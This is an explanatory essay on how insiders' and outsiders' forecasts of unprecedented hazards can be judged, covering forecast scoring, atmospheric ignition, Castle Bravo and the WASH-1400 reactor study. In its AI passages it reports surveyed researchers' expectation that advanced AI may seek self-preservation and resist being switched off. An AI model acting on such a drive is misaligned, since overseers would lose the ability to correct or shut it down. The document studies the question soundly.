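# How insiders and outsiders judged earlier novel technological risks, and what their records say about AI

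## How to judge a forecast of a hazard that has never occurred

People who introduce a new technology often have to estimate its dangers before it has caused any accident. Physicists did this before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, engineers did it for nuclear power plants and the Space Shuttle, and biologists did it in the 1970s when they learned to splice genes from one species into another. People are now doing it for artificial intelligence (AI). Insurers can use records of millions of past crashes to set car insurance prices, but when a technology has no accident record, regulators and citizens have to decide whether to rely on the judgement of the people who build it or of outsiders.

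An insider here is someone who builds, runs, funds or researches the technology. An outsider has no working role in it and may be a scientist from another field, a generalist forecaster, a campaigner or an ordinary citizen. Both have a plausible claim to be heard. Insiders know how the technology works and what went wrong in testing, but their salary or reputation often depends on its going ahead. Outsiders usually know less about how it works, and some have interests of their own. Campaigners, for example, need a danger to campaign against.

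### Expertise in the technique and expertise in the harm

Which group a person belongs to depends on the question. An engineer who can design a dam is an expert on the strength of its concrete, but may know little about how a flood would spread through the town below or how many residents would hear a warning in time. A hydrologist or an emergency planner may be the expert on how many people would die.

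Kahneman and Klein were psychologists from rival schools, Kahneman known for exposing experts' errors and Klein for studying their successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that professional intuition is reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They found that most professionals meet these conditions for only some of their tasks, which they call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for example, do better with temperature and rain than with hail. Kahneman and Klein also retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to spot which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which spread typhoid and made the hunches come true.

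Neither insiders nor outsiders meet both conditions when they forecast a catastrophe from a new technology. Insiders get constant feedback on whether their device works but none on a catastrophe it has yet to cause, and outsiders get no feedback on either. Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so how sure each side feels is little help in choosing between them.

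AI researchers show the same split. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew it only by name. It is the idea, basic to AI safety, that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. The respondents who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried, while the safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents did. "AI expert" therefore covers at least two kinds of knowledge. The survey can't establish who is right, because only about one in ten of the people invited replied, only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and reading about safety may cause worry or result from it.

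### Calibration and the Brier score

Where forecasts are plentiful, we can judge forecasters by their results instead of their credentials. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated at that level if it rains on about seventy of them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made this comparison for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

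Brier also proposed a score for the forecasts as a whole. In the version now usual for yes-or-no events, which Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, sets out, it is the average squared gap between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a day when it rains, then 80% and 10% on two days that stay dry, the squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.04, 0.64 and 0.01, which average to 0.23. Someone who said 50% every day would score 0.25.

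Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and this one does that. If the true probability of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe.

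The score is much less useful for rare hazards. Suppose an insider puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per trial and an outsider puts it at 1 in 100. After one safe trial, the insider scores 0.00000001 and the outsider 0.0001, both close to perfect. After one accident, they score 0.9998 and 0.9801, both very poor. Their forecasts differ by a factor of a hundred, but their scores are nearly the same in either case. Hoessly points out that a low score doesn't prove good calibration either. A person who answered "zero" to every question about hazards that strike once in a hundred trials would average 0.01, despite having understated the risk every time.

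A single event cannot establish whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because calibration is measured over many forecasts. A forecast of 1 in 100 is compatible with an accident tomorrow or a century without one.

### What one trial can show

One trial can still shift the odds between two forecasters. The shift is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave to it. The following figures are for the insider and outsider above and assume that the trials are equally dangerous and independent.

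| Outcome | Probability on the insider's estimate | Probability on the outsider's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe trial | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 1.01 in the insider's favour |
| One accident in one trial | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 in the outsider's favour |
| 100 safe trials | 0.990 | 0.366 | 2.7 in the insider's favour |
| 463 safe trials | 0.955 | 0.0095 | 100 in the insider's favour |

Someone who initially found the insider and the outsider equally credible would, after one safe trial, favour the insider by 50.25% to 49.75%. After one accident, the same person should be 99% confident in the outsider. It takes about 463 safe trials to shift belief towards the insider as much as one accident shifts it towards the outsider. A safe trial is therefore weak evidence against someone who warned of a 1% risk, since that person also expected the trial to go safely.

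The ratio compares only the two forecasters. An accident on the first trial would have surprised the outsider too, and it would favor a third person's forecast of 1 in 2 over the outsider's by a factor of 50.

A related rule turns a record with no accidents into an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of an accident is p per trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

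On the record alone, then, an insider needs about 300 trials without an accident to rule out a risk above 1 in 100, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 1 in 10,000. New technologies rarely have even 300. In *Science and Its Limits*, the reactor physicist Alvin Weinberg considers 1,500 reactor-years (years of operation summed across reactors) without a core melt. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would still be a 22% chance of seeing no melt in that time. Weinberg accepted that only operating experience could prove such estimates.

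Insiders can fairly answer that they know more than the number of trials, because they also have theory and component tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* supports them, arguing that an analyst should use all the available information and that falling back on the 95% bound out of caution can lead to bad decisions. Even an analyst who claims to know nothing gets an estimate that depends on the choice of formula. After 30 trials without a failure, two standard ways of expressing prior ignorance in Bayesian statistics give average risks of 3.1% and 1.6%. But an estimate of 1 in 10,000 based on theory and component tests is only as good as that theory and those tests, so somebody has to check them.

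### Three tests for old forecasts

A single outcome is weak evidence about an old forecast, so judging the forecast fairly requires more than checking whether disaster struck. The forecast can also be tested against the later accident record and against later, better science, and its original reasoning can be checked for errors.

The accident record is the most direct evidence, and near misses can add to it. It is also the easiest to misread, because a warning may prompt safeguards that prevent the accident, and the person who gave it then looks like an alarmist.

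If later measurements show that a feared reaction cannot take place, the fear was mistaken, however few trials anyone has run. Trials in which the reaction didn't occur can't settle the question alone, because the result could be luck. The measurements test only the estimate, and the person who made it may have reasoned well from the poor data of the time.

The third test is to check for argument failure, an error in the theory, model or calculation behind the estimate. When the stated risk is very small, the chance of such an error can easily exceed it. Finding an error shows that confidence in the estimate was unjustified, though the estimate may still be correct by luck. The test is also harder on insiders, because they tend to publish their calculations, while an outsider's hunch has none to check.

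All three tests give distorted results if the cases are picked because they ended badly. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information. Another added a large constant to the same forecasts, so that they always predicted something extreme. Over all the outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. When Lerch and colleagues kept only the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the lower average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. In the same way, a history made up only of disasters would make outsiders who predict disaster look more accurate than they are, so it has to include warnings that were not followed by disaster.

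### Hazards that leave no survivors

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score, because nobody would be left to fill in the accident row of the table above. The record we can observe can therefore only favour the person who gave the lower probability, even if the higher one was more accurate.

Some philosophers and scientists go further and hold that we can infer almost nothing from our survival. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, wrote that the Earth's long survival gives a "false sense of security", because observers only find themselves in places that were spared. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, quantified the effect. Suppose a catastrophe has probability P in some period, and humanity would survive it with probability Q. Among histories in which humanity survives, the share that include the catastrophe is PQ/(1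 − P + PQ). If P is 1/2 and Q is 1/10, that share is 1/11, so survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. That factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to see if they already know P. A forecaster has to infer P from what has been seen, and the long survival is itself evidence that P is low. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so an Earthling should reach the same estimate as a Martian who has the same facts but watched the Earth from safety and would have seen an extinction had there been one. Thomas also uses an analogy to explain why the opposite view is tempting. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who share a diet, their long lives are weak evidence about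 the diet. If the researcher picked the ten when they were young and all of them reached a hundred, that would be good evidence. Thomas holds that the Earth's case need not resemble that of the sought-out centenarians.

I think arithmetic decides the matter for new technologies, whichever side is right about the philosophy. Thomas's result needs a longer record than a new technology has. If we treat each year since 1945 as an equal and independent trial, then by the rule of three, eighty years without a civilisation-ending nuclear war are compatible with an annual risk of nearly 4%. Survival over so short a period is weak evidence of safety.

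### Choosing what to compare

A forecaster who has no record for a technology can use the record of a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out. For the first year of a new type of reactor, the class might be all reactors, reactors in their first year, or first-of-a-kind industrial plants. The new reactor belongs to all of these classes, and each has its own accident rate, so the estimate depends on which class the forecaster chooses. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that this problem affects versions of all the main theories of probability, including versions of the one that treats probabilities as personal degrees of belief, and not just the theory that defines probability as a frequency.

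The choice of comparison class matters a good deal in disputes between insiders and outsiders, because outsiders who cannot follow the engineering have to rely on comparisons, and insiders tend to object that their device differs from everything in the class. It often does, but insiders can make the same objection to any class that gives an unwelcome number, and they can also use it to excuse a failed forecast. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 came much sooner than the WASH-1400 reactor study had implied, and Weinberg noted that differences between that plant and those in the study could account for most of the gap.

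People disagree about what to compare AI to. Field's respondents fell into two clusters. The first saw AI as comparable to other software and tools, and mostly thought people could switch off a misbehaving system. The second saw future systems as more like a species, and expected them to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

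## Weapons physicists on atmospheric ignition and the Castle Bravo test

In 1942, some of the physicists designing the first atomic bombs wondered whether the heat of an explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread around the world. They had no comparable cases to judge from, because nobody had ever produced such heat on Earth. They calculated, correctly, that this could not happen. In 1954, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built those bombs, tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, and it exploded with about two and a half times the force they had predicted. People now cite both calculations when they argue about how far to trust insiders' safety estimates.

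### Teller's question in 1942

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, met a small group of theorists at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They discussed a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make the nuclei of deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, fuse and release far more energy. Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen, because nitrogen nuclei can also fuse.

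Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled what followed. Oppenheimer took the idea of atmospheric ignition seriously enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe estimated how likely two nitrogen nuclei were to get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Bethe remembered that Teller soon agreed, as did Oppenheimer after he returned.

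Compton left the question less settled in his memoir. He wrote that he and Oppenheimer decided that only further experiments could confirm the air was safe, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first atomic explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945.

Insiders both raised the alarm about atmospheric ignition and answered it. Bethe said that in 1942 they also thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, but it turned out to be very hard. That mistake was on the safe side for judging whether a bomb could ignite the air.

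### The physics of the 1946 report

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in the Los Alamos report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602, 1946). They finished it thirteen months after Trinity, so we can't tell from it exactly what the physicists had worked out before the test.

A reaction spreads through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The authors took the most dangerous reaction to be the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), which releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The rate at which each nitrogen nucleus gains energy is then

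gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre (about 4 × 10¹⁹), Q is the 17.7 MeV, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets stand for an average over all the collisions at a given temperature, and the ½ avoids counting each pair twice.

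The reaction cross section, σ, was unknown, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately exaggerates the danger. It assumes that any two nuclei that touch will react, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). One version of the calculation applies this figure at every energy. The other allows for the electrical repulsion between nuclei. Below about 8.6 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei can fuse only by quantum tunnelling, and the chance of that falls steeply as the energy drops. At a temperature of nearly 12 billion degrees, which physicists write as 1 MeV, each nucleus would gain about 0.42 MeV per microsecond on the first and more dangerous assumption.

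The reaction loses energy through the electrons in the air. Fusion products share their energy with other nuclei and then with electrons, which emit it as X-rays, called bremsstrahlung, when nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy gain. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

They found that the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, even on the exaggerated assumptions, but it worried them that the margin shrank as the temperature rose. They had two further reasons for confidence. First, a bomb would have to heat a large volume of air at once to keep the reaction going, because the fusion products would escape a smaller volume before giving up their energy. No bomb then planned could heat that much air. Second, in a fireball that large, the X-rays would collide with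 electrons on the way out and take still more energy from them, an effect called inverse Compton scattering.

The Trinity fireball was opaque, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, so radiation could not escape freely, which seems to leave a gap in this argument. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) covers that case. Trapped radiation would absorb so much energy that the reaction could not keep the temperature high enough. The paper also considers other reactions that might spread the fire, including those of hydrogen in steam rising from the oceans and those of particles released by the first round of fusion. The cross sections already measured for neutrons and alpha particles striking nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn, far below the 2 barns the paper assumes for nitrogen striking nitrogen.

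Wiescher and Langanke read the report's abstract as leaving the danger open for much bigger bombs, but their quotation omits the next sentence, which Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints. There the report considers bombs of the required size and concludes that Compton scattering would make a chain reaction in air impossible even then.

The report ends more cautiously than its abstract. It says it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but allows a distant probability that the air might burn in some less simple way. Even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres, it adds, might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

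That work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than was assumed in the 1946 report, and that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. The 1946 report's most worrying temperatures, around 10 MeV, are more than ten thousand times higher. These measurements are much stronger evidence than the single safe test at Trinity that the insiders were right.

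### "Three in a million"

No known calculation supports the best-known figure in this story. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the magazine *American Weekly*. According to Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

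Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The 1946 report contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. But Kent thought Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account.

Bethe rejected the number at least twice, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000, replying to Kent through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large". In the 1991 interview Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations. Teller used a similar number in an interview for Web of Stories, recalling that later work had raised the physicists' assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Either figure may be just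 a manner of speaking.

I would treat the three-in-a-million figure as evidence of the risk Compton was willing to accept, if Buck reported it correctly, and not as the physicists' estimate. The figure has still been influential, and a proposed measure of AI risk, the "Compton constant", is named after Compton.

### Dudley's challenge and the later calculations

Outsiders questioned the physicists from early on. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe that he was worried a planned underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but warned that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. That month Bethe published a reassurance, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

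The physicist H. C. Dudley reopened the question in the same journal in November 1975 with "The Ultimate Catastrophe", which recalled Compton's interview and asked for new calculations on modern computers. Bethe replied in 1976 that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. He wrote that there were many good reasons to oppose nuclear war and no need to add a false one.

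The government office responsible for nuclear weapons asked Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, for its view. Livermore's director, Batzel, replied in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (1975). He was scathing about Dudley's physics, which drew on "aether energy" and variable half-lives, but Livermore still ran the new calculations.

The physicists tested whether the air could ignite by assuming a 375-megaton bomb, equivalent to 375 million tons of TNT. They set the nitrogen cross section at five times the geometric value for energies above the electrical barrier, and held it at 1 barn far below the barrier, where fusion is actually extremely rare. The reactions still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. They tested the sea by assuming a 500-megaton bomb and more than a hundred times the real concentration of deuterium, and the water added 0.006%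 to the bomb's energy. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible".

Livermore also checked a type of reaction that might have been left out of the 1946 paper. J. R. McNally had proposed a chain in which alpha particles strike nitrogen and oxygen nuclei and release further particles that keep the reaction going. Published measurements showed that the cross sections were more than ten times too small to sustain it. In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that igniting the sea would take about twenty times its actual deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

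Dudley was wrong about the danger, as the insiders said, but his request for new calculations was reasonable and led to a stronger answer than the one from 1946. Livermore had an obvious interest in the result, but its calculations relied on measurements published in open journals, where physicists with no stake in weapons could check them.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Castle Bravo device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the predicted yield at five to six megatons, but the actual yield was 15.

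The main fuel was lithium, about 40% of it the isotope lithium-6 and most of the rest lithium-7. A neutron striking lithium-6 produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The designers assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute nothing, but fast neutrons split it too, producing more tritium. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6 did.

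Fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The military evacuated three atolls. Fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whom later died. The National Cancer Institute estimated that US tests might account for as much as 1.6% of all cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970, according to the National Security Archive. The projected share was 55% for the 82 people who were on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae.

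Kunkle and Ristvet dispute both parts of the usual explanation for the Castle Bravo fallout, that the bomb was too big and the wind changed. They found that the designers had sent the test's scientific leaders an upper limit on the yield eleven days beforehand, and that the actual yield of 15 megatons fell within the range allowed for safety. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft at a distance suited to an even larger explosion. Even at the predicted yield, the cloud would have been large enough to drop fallout on Rongelap. A later 7-megaton test in the series made a cloud nearly the same size as Bravo's.

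The story about the wind came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The test's commanders reported that the winds at the heights that mattered had differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees, within the normal error. The bomb also stood on a coral reef, because the scientists needed solid ground for their instruments, and the explosion lifted heavy coral debris that soon fell back.

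Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a Defense Department agency, so they had some reason to defend the weapon designers. If their account is right, it still does little to excuse the people who ran the test, who had allowed for the larger explosion but failed to keep its fallout off inhabited islands. That required predicting where the debris would land, which is a different skill from designing a bomb.

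### Ord's comparison

In this report and in the book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the Bravo calculation to warn against trusting the ignition calculation. Ord argues that when humanity's survival is at stake, we should demand less than a 1% chance of a major error in the calculation. Yet the same community of scientists made such an error over Bravo, even though they had worked on the problem for longer and knew more about fusion by then.

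Two cases are too few to establish an error rate. Even if they were a random sample, one failure in two would give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 98.7%. They are not a random sample, because Bravo is famous for having gone wrong.

Other tests give Ord some support. Ford (2015), in *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations*, gives a predicted yield of 7 megatons for Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test, in 1952. It produced 10.4 megatons. According to Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear testing, two of the six devices in the Castle series more than doubled their predicted yields and one fell far short. At least four of these seven predictions were therefore far off, so Bravo was not an isolated case.

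But a predicted yield is a best guess, which can miss in either direction, while the ignition calculation was a limit built on assumptions chosen to overstate the danger. It is fairer to compare that calculation with the upper limit for Bravo's yield, which held, according to Kunkle and Ristvet. An error of Bravo's size might have mattered at the extreme temperatures where the 1946 safety factor was smallest, but no bomb could heat the air to anywhere near those temperatures.

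I think Ord's comparison shows that good physicists can overlook a reaction that matters, but it is almost no evidence of how often they do. The Bravo designers went wrong by leaving out a reaction, and exaggerating the reactions already in a calculation doesn't protect against a missing one. The 1946 authors knew this, so they searched for other reactions and admitted that they might not have found them all.

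### What secrecy did to outside review

Ord points out that a typical academic paper gets more outside review than the ignition calculation did before Trinity. The physicists also wanted the bomb for their country, which could have biased their judgement. Ord suggests that, even in secret, the project could have assigned one group to make the best case against going ahead and had a separate team work through the problem independently.

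Physicists with access to the secret work did some checking. Bethe tested Teller's idea, Konopinski tested it more thoroughly, and the physicist Gregory Breit returned to it at an Oak Ridge conference in 1952. But secrecy limited even this checking, because people who don't know what a measurement is for are less likely to notice that it is the wrong one. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who measured the nitrogen reactions at Oak Ridge, recalled that nobody had directly told the experimenters why the data mattered.

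Rival programmes could not check each other. Ord quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalling that the physicist Werner Heisenberg had given no final answer on whether a fission reaction would stay under control. If Teller's fear had been correct, a German test would have been as deadly as an American one, and the Americans could not have warned the Germans without revealing their own work.

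Secrecy mainly delayed the public's access to the 1946 report. Wiescher and Langanke date its release to 1979, but Batzel was already citing it in 1975 as declassified in February 1973, so the earlier date must be right. Between 1959 and 1973, anyone who read Compton's figure in a magazine could check it against Bethe's published assurances, but not against the report. Earlier release would not have changed the answer, but it would have let outsiders see that the figure did not come from the report and that the report called for more experiments.

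Kunkle and Ristvet explain that the official Danger Area around the Bikini test site was meant mainly to stop foreign powers from learning the bombs' yields and had little to do with radiation. Officials drew its eastern edge just west of Ailinginae so that the people of Rongelap could keep fishing and gathering breadfruit there. The islanders had no part in reviewing the fallout forecasts their safety depended on.

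## Nuclear reactor accidents and the WASH-1400 estimates

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and the fragments keep giving off heat after operators shut the reactor down. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and can release radioactive material into the air. American companies were building large reactors by the 1960s, before any of them had had such an accident. The US government tried to estimate the danger in 1957 and again in 1975. The second study, WASH-1400, put the chance of a reactor's core melting at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Outsiders could read and attack that estimate from the start, and reactors have since run long enough to test it.

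### WASH-740 and the worst case

In 1957 Congress was deciding how far the government should cover claims against reactor owners after an accident. It asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, how large the damage could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). According to the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007), the laboratory's analysts assumed a reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city. They also assumed that the reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* gives the resulting estimate as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage.

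That was an upper limit, and the analysts said little about how likely it was. No commercial nuclear plant was yet operating in the United States, and engineers had no good way to predict how often complex safety systems would fail. After polling experts, the AEC put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year, but conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. An update in 1965 raised the possible deaths to 45,000, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Insiders produced the most frightening numbers in the early debate, but gave no probability that anyone could check.

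### How WASH-1400 built up a probability

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a study that would supply one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over the AEC's regulatory work, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, better known as WASH-1400, in 1975. The study took some 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen's team did not answer to the AEC's regulators or reactor programmes, but it worked mostly at AEC headquarters, and its staff came largely from the AEC and the AEC's laboratories and contractors. According to an NRC history, some AEC officials wanted to use the results to prove that reactors were safe.

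WASH-1400 was the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to an NRC fact sheet. The method estimates accident rates by combining the failure rates of parts and operators along chains of events. Rasmussen's team initially doubted the method because earlier calculations of this kind had produced failure rates too low to be consistent with experience.

A common mistake that makes risk estimates too low is treating failures as independent when they share a cause. If each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If the same flood or careless mechanic can disable both, the true figure may be close to 1 in 100. Engineers call these common mode failures, and the WASH-1400 team spent much of its effort looking for them.

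The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and splits at each safety system by whether that system works. With four systems (electric power, emergency cooling, removal of radioactivity and containment), there are 2⁴, or 16, possible paths. The other three systems need electricity, so the analyst can strike out every path on which the power fails and any of them still works. The trees for one of the reactors began with about 130,000 conceivable sequences.

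A fault tree runs the other way, from the failure of one system back through its causes to parts with recorded failure rates. In one of the team's examples, the safety systems need alternating current to run and direct current to switch them on. Losing either disables them, so the analyst adds the two probabilities of failure (0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002). Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators are both down, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, after allowing for any cause they share.

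Reactors had run for too short a time to supply most of the failure rates, so the team borrowed many from coal-fired and chemical plants. It gave most of the rates an uncertainty range spanning a factor of 10 to 100. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to estimate the uncertainty of the combined result.

Engineers could check some reliability predictions against operating experience. WASH-1400 did this for two whole safety systems and found its predictions right to within about a factor of two. A British reliability group had compared predicted and observed failure rates for some 50 pieces of equipment and found that they agreed to within a factor of four. But Congress's auditors, who had reviewed predictions for weapons and spacecraft, concluded that nobody could accurately predict the reliability of a major new system. NASA said it used similar diagrams but put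 no numbers on them because it had too little data.

### A power cut at Surry

The team analysed two plants in detail. Surry, in Virginia, is a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water liquid under high pressure, and Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, is a boiling water reactor, which lets the water turn to steam inside the reactor. One of the most important accident sequences at Surry began with a power cut.

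The plant lost power from the outside grid about once every five years, a probability of 0.2 per year. The reactor would shut down, and a backup system would have to pump in water to carry away the remaining heat. The team's fault tree gave that system a failure probability of 0.00015 without grid power. The operators could still save the core by restoring grid power within about an hour, and past power cuts suggested that they would fail to do so 20% of the time. The chance of a melted core by this route was therefore

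0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or 6 in a million per year.

The middle number shows why shared causes matter. With grid power available, the backup system would fail 4 times in 100,000. Without grid power, it relied partly on diesel generators, and Surry's two reactors shared a generator that could serve only one reactor at a time. An analyst who used the 4-in-100,000 figure, overlooking that a loss of grid power also weakened the backup system, would have put the risk at 1.6 in a million, nearly four times too low.

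The team then estimated how likely this sequence was to cause a large release of radioactivity. In about half of these cases, power would return within three hours, soon enough to run the systems that trap radioactivity. The remaining cases had a combined chance of 3 in a million per year. In about 60% of them, pressure would burst the containment, so this one sequence had roughly a 2 in a million chance per year of causing one of the largest releases in the study.

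Analyzing accident sequences in this way also revealed fixable faults. At Surry, the largest estimated releases came mainly from the failure of a pair of valves separating high-pressure pipes from low-pressure ones. If one valve failed, nobody would know until the second failed too. Monthly testing would cut the risk about twentyfold, and by 1978 the problem had been dealt with at the reactors concerned.

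### One in 20,000, and the meteorites

The team added up the sequences and got a core melt probability of 6 in 100,000 per year for Surry and 3 in 100,000 for Peach Bottom. It combined these into an average of 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. This is the core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that seriously damage the fuel. The team wrote that the true value would "almost certainly" not exceed 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. At the central estimate, the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by 1980 would have one core melt every 200 years.

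WASH-1400 notes that earlier estimates by insiders had often put the chance of a core melt at one in a million per reactor-year, fifty times lower than its own figure. Those estimates were based mainly on the rupture of a large pipe and left out more common ways to lose cooling.

The team also argued from the safety record. Commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident affecting the public, which the team said suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year. By the rule of three, that record can exclude only rates above about 1 in 670. Most of those years also came from military reactors. Commercial reactors of the type in the study had run for only about 200 reactor-years, enough to exclude only rates above about 1 in 67. Nearly all the confidence in the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 therefore had to come from its calculation.

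In its best-known result, WASH-1400 estimated that 100 reactors would together have an accident killing 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as a meteorite would kill that many Americans. Charts in the executive summary showed a far lower risk from reactors than from air crashes, fires, dam failures and earthquakes.

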